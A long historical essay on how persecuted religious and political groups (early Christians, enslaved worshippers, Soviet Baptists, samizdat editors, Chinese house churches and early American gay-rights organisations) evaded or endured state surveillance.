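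The church recovered partly because it took many of these people back. Christians who had suffered for their faith in Alexandria welcomed some of the fallen back to worship, and a synod of sixty bishops in Rome decided to restore them through penance. It expelled Novatian, a priest who thought the fallen had no hope of salvation. A test of behaviour catches people who refuse to comply but can't identify those who comply without meaning it. Economists call this preference falsification, Timur Kuran's term for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold. The commentary in *Cyprian of Carthage On the Lapsed* suggests that many people who used a false certificate trusted God to know what they really believed.

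Nobody knows why enforcement stopped. Clarke finds no hint of a general amnesty and thinks the persecution "merely petered out". Christians were speaking of it as over by March 251, about three months before Decius died. Schubert blames the short reign rather than the village officials, who did their job well. Part of the explanation may be that a certificate proved only what somebody had done on one day. Once the villagers had their certificates, the officials' work was finished, and keeping Christians from meeting again would have required a different and much more demanding kind of surveillance.

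### Worship beyond the patrols

Owners controlled the working day of enslaved Christians in the American South, and patrols controlled the roads at night. Legislators added restrictions, such as the bans on teaching that followed the panic over David Walker's pamphlet. Owners often allowed worship in a white-run church and forbade it elsewhere. Some forbade even prayer, and Christianity Today's *secret religion of slaves* (1992) describes slaves who risked flogging to attend secret meetings. Historians call this hidden worship the "invisible institution", a phrase in the subtitle of Albert Raboteau's *Slave Religion*.

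Christianity Today's *The Inconceivable Start of African-American Christianity* (2014) quotes Peter Randolph, a slave in Prince George County, Virginia, until 1847, who explained that slaves who could not meet on the plantation gathered in the swamp, "out of reach of the patrols". They agreed on a time and place, and the first to arrive broke boughs and bent them towards the spot to guide the rest. Wash Wilson, another former slave, remembered that people sang "Steal Away to Jesus" to announce a meeting that night, so an owner could hear the announcement without understanding it.

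Slaves' secret worship needed little that the authorities could confiscate. Most slaves could not read the Bible, so they explained its texts through the verses of spirituals. Unlicensed preachers worked alongside those whom owners had hired. A law against teaching slaves to read could therefore keep pamphlets from them without ending their religion.

According to Christian Ethics Today's *The Black Church in the South During Slavery*, many white owners and clergy preached strict obedience, and they insisted that slaves attend white-controlled churches because they feared independent worship would lead to rebellion. Many slaves thought these churches mocked the true Christian message of equality and liberation. In their own meetings, their preachers spoke about freedom. Slaves already disliked slavery, but secret worship gave them a shared argument that it was wrong, based on the same Bible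 their owners claimed to obey.

Patrols looked for these gatherings and sometimes found them. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *enslaved women and religion* quotes W. L. Bost, interviewed in North Carolina around 1936, who recalled that the patrollers would "catch us and beat us good" and that people kept trying anyway. Many meetings escaped detection because a few men on horseback could not watch every swamp at night. Others survived discovery because owners wanted enslaved people's labour. A beating was terrible, but it usually left the worshipper in the same quarters among the same friends, whereas a state that imprisons a believer takes him away from his congregation. Some owners probably also ignored prayer in the cabins. The testimony comes mainly from people who lived to tell it, often decades later, so it is weak evidence about groups that the patrols broke up for good.

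### The Soviet Baptists

Soviet officials relied on registering congregations. According to an official account in *Soviet Policy towards Evangelicals*, a congregation could begin its activities only after the Council for Religious Affairs, a government body, had registered it. The state undermined this system between 1959 and 1964, when it struck many congregations off the register and their members went on meeting illegally.

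In 1960 the leaders of the officially recognised Baptist union issued revised statutes and sent their regional officials a secret letter of instructions. Opponents of the changes broke away in August 1961 and later formed their own Council of Churches. Their refusal to operate on the state's terms made them criminals, but they made little effort to hide. In May 1978 the Rostov congregation told the chairman of the city's executive committee that it would soon hold an important prayer meeting. Two days before the meeting, the police began mass arrests and pulled people out of bed. Earlier that spring they had pushed worshippers into buses, and in March alone they jailed more than seventy for ten to fifteen days, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Persecution of Believers, 1978* (2021).

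The Baptists did hide their presses. Their secret publishing house was called Khristianin ("The Christian"). Time's *Submission to God Alone* published an account of its methods that Georgy Vins, the Council's secretary, gave after American negotiators had secured his release. Local Baptists bought paper in amounts too small to make any shop suspicious and hoarded it until they had a ton or more. A printing team then arrived with an offset press that came apart and fitted into several suitcases, so the team could take it away as soon as the job was done.

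Paper was the weak point, because large stocks of it couldn't be moved quickly. On 24 October 1974, after several days of helicopter surveillance, between 180 and 200 police and KGB men under a general surrounded a farmhouse in the Latvian woods. They seized a home-made press, nine tons of paper and 15,000 printed Gospels, and arrested seven workers. The authorities probably hadn't known about the farm for long, or they would have raided it before so much paper accumulated. Khristianin survived the raid, and by Vins's account it was still printing thousands of Bibles and pamphlets when he left the country in 1979. Vins was not a neutral witness, but what the KGB found at the farm supports his description of how the Baptists worked.

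The state punished the people it could find. The Baptists' own Council reported that by November 1974 courts had sentenced more than a thousand Baptists to long prison terms, and that two Council members had received their third sentences. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Lecture by Furov (USSR Council for Religious Affairs)* (2024) summarises a New Year appeal to the government in which the Baptists complained of fines, discrimination at work and healthy children being sent to schools for the "subnormal".

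These measures hurt the movement but did not end it. Time's *Baptists Besieged* reported that it was apparently flourishing and attracting young people, although nobody could estimate its size because most of its churches were unregistered. Publicity gave it some protection. Its members compiled detailed records of arrests, as Lithuania's Catholics did in their chronicle, and foreign churches and Amnesty International received appeals on behalf of prisoners. According to Rowe's *Soviet Policy towards Evangelicals*, the government gave registered churches more freedom while growing more hostile to unregistered ones. This gave believers a legal way to worship and left the police with fewer people to pursue.

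The Soviet authorities could usually find the believers but not the printers. They did not imprison everyone they identified. Rostov's worshippers went home after two weeks and could meet again, but it was much harder to recover from losing a press and seven printers.

### China's house churches

In China, gaps in control came more from officials' choices. After the Communists took power in 1949, the government brought Protestants into a state-approved body, the Three-Self Patriotic Movement, and many who would not join worshipped at home. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, even the approved churches closed, so Protestants could worship together only in secret. Officials began reopening churches in 1979, but many house churches preferred to stay outside the system.

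Estimates of these churches' membership up to about 2017 differ by tens of millions, because the secrecy that protected them also left little evidence of their size. Official figures relied mainly on registered churches and so missed most members of the secret ones. Surveys reached some of these members, but a believer may not admit an illegal affiliation to a stranger. Missionary organisations relied more on reports from the secret churches themselves, whose leaders might overstate growth or count people who also attended a registered church.

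Concealment mattered most under Mao, when people who were discovered could face prison or worse. In later decades, neighbours could hardly have missed a house church with a few hundred members, and local officials in many places knew about such churches but left them alone as long as they stayed quiet and out of politics. Their safety depended on that tolerance, which the government reduced with stricter regulations in 2018.

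## Samizdat: copying by readers in the Soviet bloc

Other Soviet dissenters circulated samizdat, uncensored texts that readers copied and passed on themselves. To take part, a reader needed only a typewriter, carbon paper and a few trusted friends, not the hidden presses and paper stocks that the Baptists relied on. The word samizdat joins the Russian for "self" and "publish". A Chronicle of Current Events' *Underground News in the USSR* (2017) quotes the translator John Crowfoot, who traces the practice of passing around unpublished documents in Russia back to at least the nineteenth century.

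Samizdat readers copied novels, poems and letters of protest, as well as a news bulletin, the Chronicle of Current Events, which reported on political trials, searches and prison camps from 1968 to 1983. The KGB, the Soviet security police, knew the names of people behind the Chronicle within weeks of the first issue but took fifteen years to stop it. The Chronicle is therefore a useful case for studying how much a movement's survival depends on hiding and how much on the authorities' reluctance to act.

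### How readers copied a text

The process had four steps.

1. A typist stacked thin sheets with carbon paper between them and struck the keys hard enough to mark every sheet at once.
2. She gave the copies to people she trusted, often keeping one to type from again.
3. Each recipient read the text and, if willing, retyped it with a fresh stack of paper and passed on the new copies.
4. A reader with news for the editors told the person who had supplied the copy, who told his own supplier, and so on back to the start.

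The number of copies per typing depended on the paper and the machine. The Chronicle's editors usually made one top copy and five carbons, according to *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, published by A Chronicle of Current Events. The New York Review of Books mentions stacks of up to ten or fifteen sheets of onionskin, a very thin paper that was easy to hide but not always available. The scholar Ann Komaromi, interviewed by Alfaro, says most of the people known as typists were women whom authors or editors asked, and sometimes paid, to make exact copies. Readers who retyped a text out of enthusiasm, by contrast, could change whatever they liked.

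The editors attached a warning to the fourth step in December 1968, telling readers not to follow the chain back themselves because anyone who did would look like a police informer (English translation in A Chronicle of Current Events, *Human Rights Year continues*, 2013). So an ordinary reader knew one supplier and a handful of recipients. This was close to a cell structure, although nobody had to assign readers to cells.

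Suppose that each typing yields six copies and that every recipient retypes the text once.

| Round | People typing | New copies | Copies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 258 |

After three rounds there are 258 copies, and no recipient has dealt with more than seven other people. Real chains produced fewer copies, since many readers must have been too frightened or too busy to type. If only half the recipients retype the text, three rounds produce 6, 18 and 54 copies, or 78 altogether. With six copies per typing, each round produces more copies than the last only if more than one recipient in six retypes the text.

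That became harder as issues of the Chronicle grew from 51 pages in 1972 to 182 by 1978 (A Chronicle of Current Events, *About*, 2026). The forty-three typists in the example would together type about 2,200 pages for the shorter issue and about 7,800 for the longer one.

Mistakes and arrests do the most damage near the start of a chain. If one of the first six recipients mistypes a name, the mistake spreads to the six copies she makes and the thirty-six made from those, which is 42 of the 258. If the police arrest her before she types, those 42 copies never exist, but the other 216 do. Arresting someone in the last round removes only one copy, while arresting the first typist before she types prevents all of them, unless someone else has the material.

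The editors asked readers to copy carefully, but errors still got through. One copy that reached the bulletin's English translators named Rokityansky in an item about a different man, Raketsky. The KGB later questioned Rokityansky. Because the bulletin reported who had done what against the state, such a mistake could have hurt someone.

The KGB could also match a text to the typewriter that produced it. In August 1973 it told Ernst Orlovsky of Leningrad that an essay seized from another man had come from his machine, and that December it told Malva Landa of Moscow much the same. *An unpublished decree, December 1972* (2021), from A Chronicle of Current Events, describes both cases. The New York Review of Books says the state registered every typewriter so that it could trace what was typed. But KGB officers had already searched both flats, so they may have made these matches from what they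 found there rather than from a register.

### Editors whose names the KGB knew

The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya started the Chronicle while on maternity leave in the spring of 1968. News of camps, trials and open letters was piling up in Moscow, and she and her friends wanted a regular publication to report it. The first issue, dated 30 April, was twenty-something pages long. She told the Institute of Modern Russia that she typed seven copies, gave six away and kept the seventh to make more from.

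Gorbanevskaya got her material from friends and, according to one contributor's interview held by the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, from dozens of "occasional correspondents". The contributor remembered bringing her a piece of news and being told, "Sit down and write it!" The editors kept the tone dry and signed nothing. Over the years they covered 424 political trials, none of which ended in an acquittal.

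The Chronicle's issues are numbered up to 65, but readers received 63. The KGB seized No. 59 while the editors were finishing it, and No. 65 never circulated.

On 11 June 1968, six weeks after the date on the first issue, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent a copy to the Communist Party's Central Committee. His covering note, published as Bukovsky Archives' *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016), named Gorbanevskaya, the physicist Pavel Litvinov and the historian Pyotr Yakir among those who had prepared the issue and were circulating it. He credited "operational information", which could mean informers or telephone taps. Investigators later played a Crimean Tatar activist recordings of Yakir's calls, so the KGB did tap them at some point.

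By June 1968, then, the KGB had finished collecting, reading and identifying, three of the five steps of suppression. Gorbanevskaya nonetheless compiled ten issues and was working on the eleventh when officers arrested her on 24 December 1969, a year and a half after Andropov's note. She hid her source papers in her desk and coat, and the searchers missed them. Some were in handwriting that could have identified other contributors. The eleventh issue came out on schedule with a report of her arrest. She was in psychiatric confinement until February 1972, and the critic Anatoly Jakobson became the main editor.

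Imperfect surveillance helped protect Gorbanevskaya's colleagues and her material, but she herself had stayed free because the KGB had not yet chosen to arrest her.

### Case 24

In January 1972 the KGB began searching flats and making arrests in Moscow, Kiev, Vilnius and other cities, all under file number 24. By the end of the year it was clear that the file concerned the Chronicle. In June the KGB arrested Yakir, the son of a general whom Stalin's regime had executed. Time reported that Yakir had spent his childhood and much of his adult life in prison, and that he had told friends he no longer had the strength to resist torture. In September the KGB arrested his fellow activist Victor Krasin, and both men started to cooperate.

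On 4 November the investigators let Yakir's daughter Irina visit him. *Case 24 (part one)* (2013), the English version of the report in the bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, describes the meeting. With two investigators present, Yakir told her that he now thought the Chronicle was harmful, and that each new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and bring new arrests. The investigators added that those arrested would not necessarily have worked on that issue.

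On 3 January 1973 the KGB kept its word and arrested Irina Belogorodskaya, an engineer. According to her husband, in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Case 24 (part two)* (2013), the investigator linked the arrest to the appearance of issue No. 27 while knowing that she had taken no part in producing it. Punishing someone else allowed the police to put pressure on the anonymous typists without identifying them, as long as the typists cared about the person punished.

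For the rest, the investigators relied on confrontations, in which Yakir or Krasin repeated an accusation in front of a suspect who had denied everything. Markov, from the town of Obninsk, had denied retyping and circulating the Chronicle, but admitted it after Yakir accused him in person. If the authorities could have traced every typewriter, they would presumably have had an easier way to prove that he had retyped it. Krasin also told friends who were still free that people could not protect themselves just by giving up opposition. They would have to testify fully about themselves and others, because the authorities wanted guarantees.

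Many refused to confirm the testimony. Yuly Kim, Irina Yakir's husband, would not confirm what Pyotr Yakir or Viktor Krasin said about him. Tatyana Velikanova, Tatyana Khodorovich and Sergei Kovalyov, who belonged to the same human rights group as the two men, refused all cooperation, including with the handwriting analysis. The KGB questioned Irina Yakir for two and a half months, sometimes daily. She had a two-month-old baby, so they questioned her in a police station, where she could nurse during breaks. At first she refused to answer, and in the end she confirmed only testimony about herself.

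The trial of Yakir and Krasin opened on 27 August 1973. By then the case filled 150 volumes, and investigators had questioned more than two hundred people (A Chronicle of Current Events, *The Trial of Yakir & Krasin*, 2013). Both men pleaded guilty, and days after the verdict they repented again before foreign journalists, in an appearance partly shown on Soviet television. The court gave each of them three years in prison and three in exile. An appeal court cut the prison terms to roughly the time already served and sent the men to provincial cities in central Russia. Krasin's wife, who had told investigators where she had hidden papers in the Siberian forest, received a pardon. Belogorodskaya, who had testified against several people, went home after eleven months.

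The editors of A Chronicle of Current Events stopped publishing after No. 27, in October 1972, and resumed on 7 May 1974, when they released Nos. 28, 29 and 30 together. In their preface, *To readers of the "Chronicle"* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2013), they blamed the break on the KGB's threats to answer each issue with arrests. They had decided that staying silent would help the KGB use a "tactic of hostages". Kovalyov, Velikanova and Khodorovich also gave up their anonymity. At a press conference they handed out the issues and signed a statement that they considered it their duty to circulate the Chronicle as widely as they could. They hoped that taking responsibility would make it harder for the KGB to implicate others.

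### Why the KGB preferred a warning

Most people the KGB caught holding dissenting opinions never went to court. Officers called them in for a talk, or had them criticised at a workplace meeting, and recorded this as "prophylactic" treatment. The KGB's figures come from a top-secret report that Andropov sent to the Central Committee in October 1975, translated in the Bukovsky Archives as *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (2018).

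| People the KGB dealt with | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal punishment, all offences | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Criminal punishment for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 381 | 348 |
| Prophylactic treatment, all reasons | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Prophylactic treatment for "politically harmful views" | 35,316 | 34,700 |
| Criminal punishment after earlier prophylactic treatment | 100 | 50 |

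For every person the courts punished for agitation and propaganda over these eight years, the KGB gave prophylactic treatment to ninety-six for their views. Of the roughly 121,000 people it treated for any reason, only 150, or about one in eight hundred, later received a criminal sentence. Andropov wanted credit for this, so the figures should be read with caution. Many of these people had probably never been likely to commit a crime, and a person who stopped talking to friends about politics would count as a success even if he had kept his opinions and only learned to misrepresent them.

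Dissidents, however, often ignored these talks because nothing obliged them to comply, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Decree of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR*. In October 1972 Andropov and the procurator-general, Roman Rudenko, asked for something stronger. They claimed in a letter, included in A Chronicle of Current Events' *KGB warnings* (2019), that the KGB had uncovered 3,096 politically harmful groups in five years and dealt with 13,602 of their members. Most, they wrote, had "drawn the correct conclusions", but some had not. That December they obtained a decree, never published by the government, that let the KGB issue formal warnings for acts that broke no criminal law. Officers could bring in anyone who ignored the summons, and the warning would count against the person at any later trial. The KGB issued 981 such warnings in 1973 and 1974.

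The KGB gave Yuly Kim a written warning on 18 December 1973. It listed "systematic preparation" of the Chronicle, meetings with foreign correspondents, singing anti-Soviet songs in private homes, and knowing about the activities of his wife, Irina Yakir. She had received her own warning two months earlier, which mentioned that she had helped to collect material for the Chronicle. An officer let her read the decree, which he kept in a folder marked "secret". She signed the record but refused to promise to stop. The KGB knew what both of them had done, but it let them go home.

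Trials caused the Soviet leadership more trouble than talks did. The Chronicle had begun largely as a report on a trial, so every new prosecution gave the editors something to publish and foreign newspapers something to repeat. In the 1970s the government was also pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with the West. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official, wrote in *Chernyaev diary (3 January 1976)* (2018) that he thought the real purpose of a later Andropov memorandum was to justify continuing to jail people despite protests from the détente partners.

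That memorandum, dated 29 December 1975 and translated for the National Security Archive (1975), deals mostly with complaints from the French and Italian Communist parties. Andropov assured his colleagues that in especially harsh cases the KGB considered the interests of its foreign friends as far as possible, but argued that it could not give up prosecution because dissent would grow into something worse. He presented prevention as the KGB's main method, and claimed that prevention alone had broken up 1,839 anti-Soviet groups at the formative stage between 1971 and 1974. He also praised two other ways to avoid a trial, stripping people of their citizenship and exiling them, or letting them emigrate to Israel.

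A warning therefore took little effort and stopped most people. The KGB usually knew the names of the few who continued. Whether they stayed free depended on how much trouble the leadership would accept for jailing them.

### Lithuanian priests and Polish printers

In March 1972, Catholic priests and nuns in Lithuania, then a Soviet republic, began the Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania, a samizdat bulletin modeled on the Moscow Chronicle and mainly about the persecution of Catholics. The two bulletins exchanged reports. The Lithuanian editors also covered Kovalyov's prosecution, noting that the indictment accused him of reviving the Moscow Chronicle and editing Nos. 28 to 34.

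The Lithuanian bulletin reached 81 issues and ran until March 1989, more than five years after the Moscow one had stopped. Both faced the same KGB and used the same methods, so parishes probably account for the difference. A church already has places to meet, people who trust one another and a supply of clergy who expect to serve for life, whereas the Moscow editors came from a circle of intellectuals whom the state could jail or push abroad one at a time. Timing also helped, because the Lithuanian bulletin was still running when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the state soon arrested far fewer people for what they wrote.

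Polish publishers returned to something like the Baptists' method. From the later 1970s they used duplicators and printing presses to produce books and newspapers in thousands of copies. Polish exiles and Western sympathisers sent money and smuggled in machines and ink, especially after the government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the trade union Solidarity. With a duplicator, one typist cuts a single stencil and a small team runs off the whole edition, so readers do not need to type anything and errors do not multiply from copy to copy. But heavy equipment and stocks of paper brought their own risks. Publishers could bear the loss of a machine if they had others elsewhere and someone abroad to help replace it. Solidarity had millions of members when it was legal, so the Polish underground had far more potential helpers than the Moscow editors ever did.

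### What broke the Moscow Chronicle

The KGB took years to stop all the editors who had named themselves in May 1974. It arrested Kovalyov that December, and a court gave him seven years in the camps and three in exile. The next month officers searched Khodorovich's flat for seven hours and took a large quantity of material, The New York Review of Books reported at the time. She emigrated in 1977. Velikanova carried on until her arrest in November 1979, five and a half years after she had told the world's press that she was distributing the Chronicle. Alexander Lavut took over for two issues, and the KGB arrested him in 1980. Yury Shikhanovich compiled most of the rest. No more issues appeared after his arrest in November 1983, although people went on collecting information and publishing it elsewhere.

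This sequence mainly reflects a greater readiness to put people in prison, not better surveillance. The KGB had known names since 1968, and Velikanova had supplied her own. Relations with the West collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which left the leadership with less goodwill to lose. But the end of détente can't be the whole reason, because the KGB arrested Velikanova a month before the invasion. The arrests were also part of a wider campaign. Time's *The KGB* described the democratic movement under Andropov as "all but crushed", with punishments chosen to suit each dissident.

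The Chronicle had also become harder to produce. No. 63, dated 31 December 1981, was 230 pages long and did not appear in Moscow until March 1983. A typist had to do several times as much work as in 1972 to pass on news that was more than a year old. Prison and emigration had removed most of the people who knew how to compile an issue and whom contributors trusted. The confessions of 1972 and 1973 had done less lasting harm, because the Chronicle resumed afterwards with new editors and longer issues.

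Gaps in surveillance protected the readers more than the editors. Case 24 led investigators to more than two hundred people, but the KGB probably never identified most of those who retyped the Chronicle at home. If the KGB's figures are even roughly right, a summons and a talk were enough to stop most people, and copying could continue only if more than about one recipient in six was willing to type. A KGB that could find every typist might have ended the Chronicle's circulation with warnings alone, even if its well-known editors had stayed free.

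## Early gay-rights networks

Gay Americans in the 1950s had to hide who they were, whereas samizdat readers had to hide texts, which they could at least try to burn if the police came. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, homosexuality was illegal in every state when the Mattachine Society, the first lasting gay-rights group in the United States, began in 1950. The laws punished sexual acts, so joining a club was no crime. In practice, though, a name on a membership list amounted to a confession, and an employer who saw it could fire the person without a trial.

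Fear of being named made it hard to start a group. *Harry Hay*, by the historian Jonathan Ned Katz, contains the recollections of the Mattachine's main founder, a Communist who taught music history at a left-wing school in Los Angeles. Hay had the idea at a party in August 1948 and telephoned the other guests the next day. They told him he was mad, but agreed to think about it if ministers and psychologists would sponsor the group. The ministers and psychologists said they would consider lending their names once a group existed.

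Two years later Hay found his first recruit, Rudi Gernreich, a refugee from the Nazis who later became a famous fashion designer. In the autumn of 1950 the two men took a petition against the Korean War to a gay beach in Santa Monica and collected five hundred signatures. They used the petition to start conversations about the government's dismissals of gay employees. The men they spoke to all agreed that something should be done, but none could think of anything he could do without committing himself. Although they had publicly opposed a war their country was fighting, most would not join a gay organisation.

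That November Hay handed a prospectus in an envelope to Bob Hull, a student he guessed was gay. Two days later Hull turned up with two friends, Chuck Rowland and Dale Jennings, and they started work.

### Cells and a respectable front

Hay based his design on the Freemasons of eighteenth-century Austria and the Communist Party's underground years in the 1930s. The founders planned a pyramid of five levels, called orders, with themselves at the top. One or two people from a higher order would sit in each group below. As an order grew, it would divide into cells whose members did not know those in other cells, much like the secret churches' small groups. Members also used aliases.

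A newcomer started in a discussion group, usually at a friend's invitation. He could talk about homosexuality there without saying whether he was gay, and the organisers could get to know him before telling him more. According to The Atavist Magazine (2018), members joined hands and swore that no young person would have to face "the maelstrom of deviation" alone.

The founders also set up a legal corporation, the Mattachine Foundation, which could write letters and hire lawyers. Its address was the home of Hay's mother, who served as a director. Jacobs (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argues from the group's archives that the leaders deliberately kept the organisations loosely connected so that they could show different audiences different things. A politician could deal with the Foundation without hearing about the orders.

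The historian Douglas Charles reports in Time that the FBI monitored Hay closely as a Communist but never scrutinised him as a gay activist, because he kept those two lives strictly apart. Hull and Rowland were less lucky. One informant told agents that they were homosexuals who lived together, and another, probably their landlord, had noticed gay literature in their apartment.

The group's best early success began in the spring of 1952, when Los Angeles police arrested Jennings. A vice officer accused him of soliciting, which Jennings denied. Police commonly sent officers to pose as gay men and arrested those who responded, which activists called entrapment. Jennings told the court that he was homosexual but innocent. An anonymous Citizens' Committee to Outlaw Entrapment raised money across the country and invited the press, though Hay recalled that no reporter came. By Jennings's account,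 the jury deliberated for forty hours, all but one juror favored acquittal, and the city then dropped the case.

The hidden network could pay for a defence, but it needed somebody to appear in court under his own name. Jennings could do so partly because the police had already exposed him. He wrote afterwards that his name had stopped being "good" when they arrested him. News of the victory brought in many new members, who soon wanted a different kind of organisation.

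### Why the members gave up secrecy

In February 1953 the Mattachine Foundation declared that it took no position on political matters except those touching homosexuality. On 12 March, the *Los Angeles Mirror* columnist Paul Coates reported that a "strange new pressure group" was asking candidates for promises. He wrote that its legal adviser had been an unfriendly witness before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged Communists, and warned that a "well-trained subversive" might turn such a group into a political weapon. The founders liked the column and printed twenty thousand copies.

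Many newer members were horrified by rumours that their leaders were Communists. They were already at risk as homosexuals and did not want to look like Communists too. They couldn't check the rumours because the organization hid its leaders' identities from members as well as the police, a structure that in 1953 looked much like a Communist front. The suspicion was partly true, since several of the founders had belonged to the party.

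The dispute peaked at a convention in Los Angeles that April. Hay remembered five hundred people attending, but another participant thought there were no more than 160. On the second day the founders heard that a congressional committee was coming west to investigate non-profit foundations. If asked about party membership, they would have had to invoke their right against self-incrimination, so they decided to withdraw. Members elected new leaders at conventions in April and May, according to the Online Archive of California's *Finding aid of the Mattachine Society Project Collection*.

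Hay regarded his successors as timid people who wanted to be respectable. But the encyclopedia entry *Mattachine Society* reports that the new leaders readily used their own names, while the radicals had been reluctant to identify themselves in public. Even so, the group was not bold. Park (2024) found that the New York branch avoided politics until 1965 and had little influence beyond its 450 members.

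### The Daughters of Bilitis and their mailing list

The Daughters of Bilitis, the first American lesbian rights organisation, began in San Francisco in 1955 as a secret social club. Its founders, who included the couple Del Martin and Phyllis Lyon, wanted somewhere to meet other than bars, which the police raided. A year later they started a magazine, *The Ladder*. Its first issue had seventeen paid subscribers and a mailing list of about two hundred people, including psychiatrists and lawyers whom the editors had picked out of the telephone directory. An anniversary issue, The Ladder (1957), described fear as the immediate problem the group had to overcome to grow.

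The magazine's second issue carried an article by "Ann Ferguson" called "Your Name is Safe", which assured readers that the Daughters advocated no illegal acts. A USSO essay by the researcher Catherine Kelly, also called *Your Name is Safe*, explains that Ferguson was really Lyon, who was using a false name while promising safety to nervous readers. She dropped the pseudonym in January 1957, but others kept theirs, and as late as 1968 the group advised new members not to use their real names.

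The Daughters protected the mailing list by making only two copies. The list also included professionals, which may have offered some cover, since a woman's name on it did not prove that she was a lesbian. Subscriptions stayed around a thousand for most of the magazine's life and reached about 3,800 near the end. Subscribers held reading parties and passed copies among friends, so many more women read the magazine than a thief could have identified from the list.

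In 1970 the magazine's editor, Barbara Grier, and the group's president, Rita Laporte, took the subscription list. Members who found the office in disarray blamed the police or the FBI. Grier and Laporte moved the magazine to Nevada, where it lasted two more years. Keeping so few copies of the list had made it harder for the government to get, but it also let two insiders take the whole subscription base.

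### What the FBI knew

The FBI learned a great deal about these groups, mostly from human sources. Its inquiry into the Mattachine began with an informant's tip, according to MuckRock, a website that publishes government records. The FBI's *Organizations* page dates the inquiry from 1953 to 1956. Agents therefore did most of this work after the founders had lost control, so it did little to test Hay's cells.

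The informants often thought they were helping their own organizations. David Finn, a prominent Mattachine member, gave agents membership lists to prove that the society contained no Communists, and the FBI passed his information to the Justice Department for possible prosecutions. The editor of *ONE*, a gay magazine that people from the Mattachine had helped to start in Los Angeles, identified contributors who used pseudonyms. Charles thinks she probably hoped to protect the magazine. Jennings's brother-in-law, who printed *ONE*, also talked to agents.

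Agents also attended the Daughters' public panels, and when Martin and Lyon read their FBI files in 1981, they were surprised by how many of the participants had been agents. The Online Archive of California's *Series 1. Federal Bureau of Investigation Files 1953-1984* shows that the bureau's San Francisco file on the group starts in 1956. The researcher Dan Siminoski sued in 1983 for files on gay groups, and USC's *Dan Siminoski collection on Federal Bureau of Investigation surveillance of gays* holds about 7,000 pages of copies.

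The government could name many of the organisers but did not close the organisations. It had no law against the groups, which is why the FBI hoped to build an obscenity case against *ONE*. The government could do far more to individuals, above all by getting them fired.

### Arrests, dismissals and the people nobody caught

In April 1950 J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, sent the White House, the Civil Service Commission and the armed services a list of 393 people alleged to be federal employees whom the Washington police had arrested since 1947 on "charges of sexual irregularities". Four days later a search of fingerprint files found 363 federal employees with arrests for sex offences, according to *FBI and Homosexuality*, a chronology on the gay history website OutHistory. The two lists may overlap. Hoover made this reporting a uniform policy in 1951, and in 1953 President Eisenhower's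 Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" grounds for dismissal throughout the federal government.

One arrest could hurt a man's career for years. Police arrested Carmel Offie in a Washington park in 1943, and the CIA dismissed him in 1950 after Senator Joseph McCarthy raised the case. The FBI leaked the arrest again in 1951. When Offie looked for another federal job in January 1953, the FBI told the Civil Service Commission about the arrest, and he lost the offer after a congressional committee informed the White House.

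Nobody knows how many gay people worked for the government, so any estimate of the share it caught is rough. Somewhat more than 200,000 federal civilians worked in and around Washington at the time. Hay's prospectus estimated that ten per cent of the population was homosexual. That would mean at least 20,000 of these workers, and the 393 people on Hoover's list would be about two per cent of them. Hay's figure is probably too high. If the true share was two per cent, a little over 4,000 of the workers were gay, and the list included just under a tenth of them. On either estimate, three years of arrests had missed about nine in ten or more.

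Historians usually put the number of dismissals over the whole campaign in the thousands, but no total is reliable because many people resigned before they could be fired. Police made most of their arrests in parks, bars and public lavatories, so a couple living quietly at home ran a much smaller risk than a man who went to those places to meet other men.

### From hidden readers to public claims

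The Post Office could easily inspect the magazine *ONE* because it was sent by mail. The postmaster of Los Angeles, Otto Olesen, withheld the October 1954 issue as obscene, objecting to a lesbian love story, a poem and an advertisement for a Swiss gay magazine. *ONE* sued and lost twice in the lower courts. In January 1958, the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in a brief unsigned order, *One, Inc. v. Olesen*. This was the Court's first decision concerning homosexuality, and it meant that postmasters could no longer treat a magazine as obscene merely because it defended gay people.

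The staff and readers could stay hidden while the corporation fought the case. The magazine depended on their secrecy for contributors and customers, but it needed the Court's ruling to secure its right to use the mail.

The federal government dismissed Frank Kameny from his job as an astronomer because he was gay. After the lower courts rejected his claim, he petitioned the Supreme Court himself in 1961, but it refused to hear the case. That year he and Jack Nichols founded the Mattachine Society of Washington, which wrote openly to officials demanding an end to the ban on employing gay people. Kameny had already lost his career, so the threat of dismissal that kept other federal employees quiet had much less force against him.

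Kameny's members still needed protection. MuckRock reports that Nichols did most of his activism as "Warren Adkins" because his father was an FBI agent who feared for his own career. In 1962 William Scarberry, who claimed to be a disenchanted member, tried and failed to get the membership list for the FBI. A few people could therefore speak publicly for a larger group whose members' names the government did not have.

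In 1965 Kameny and Barbara Gittings, who then edited *The Ladder*, worked on the first picket lines against the ban. The June issue of *The Ladder* (1966) included an article by Kameny attacking the government, a report on entrapment and a column of court cases. The magazine now published political arguments as well as reassurance for lonely readers. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban in 1975.

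### Germany's open movement

Hay's 1950 prospectus cited the Nazi persecution of homosexuals. Germany had a large, open movement decades before the United States did. The physician Magnus Hirschfeld helped found the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee in Berlin in 1897 to campaign against Paragraph 175, the law that punished sex between men. In 1919 he opened an Institute for Sexual Science, which treated patients and built up a large library. Berlin in the 1920s had dozens of gay and lesbian bars, and gay and lesbian magazines were sold publicly. In 1929 a parliamentary committee voted to repeal Paragraph 175, but the full parliament never voted on the proposal.

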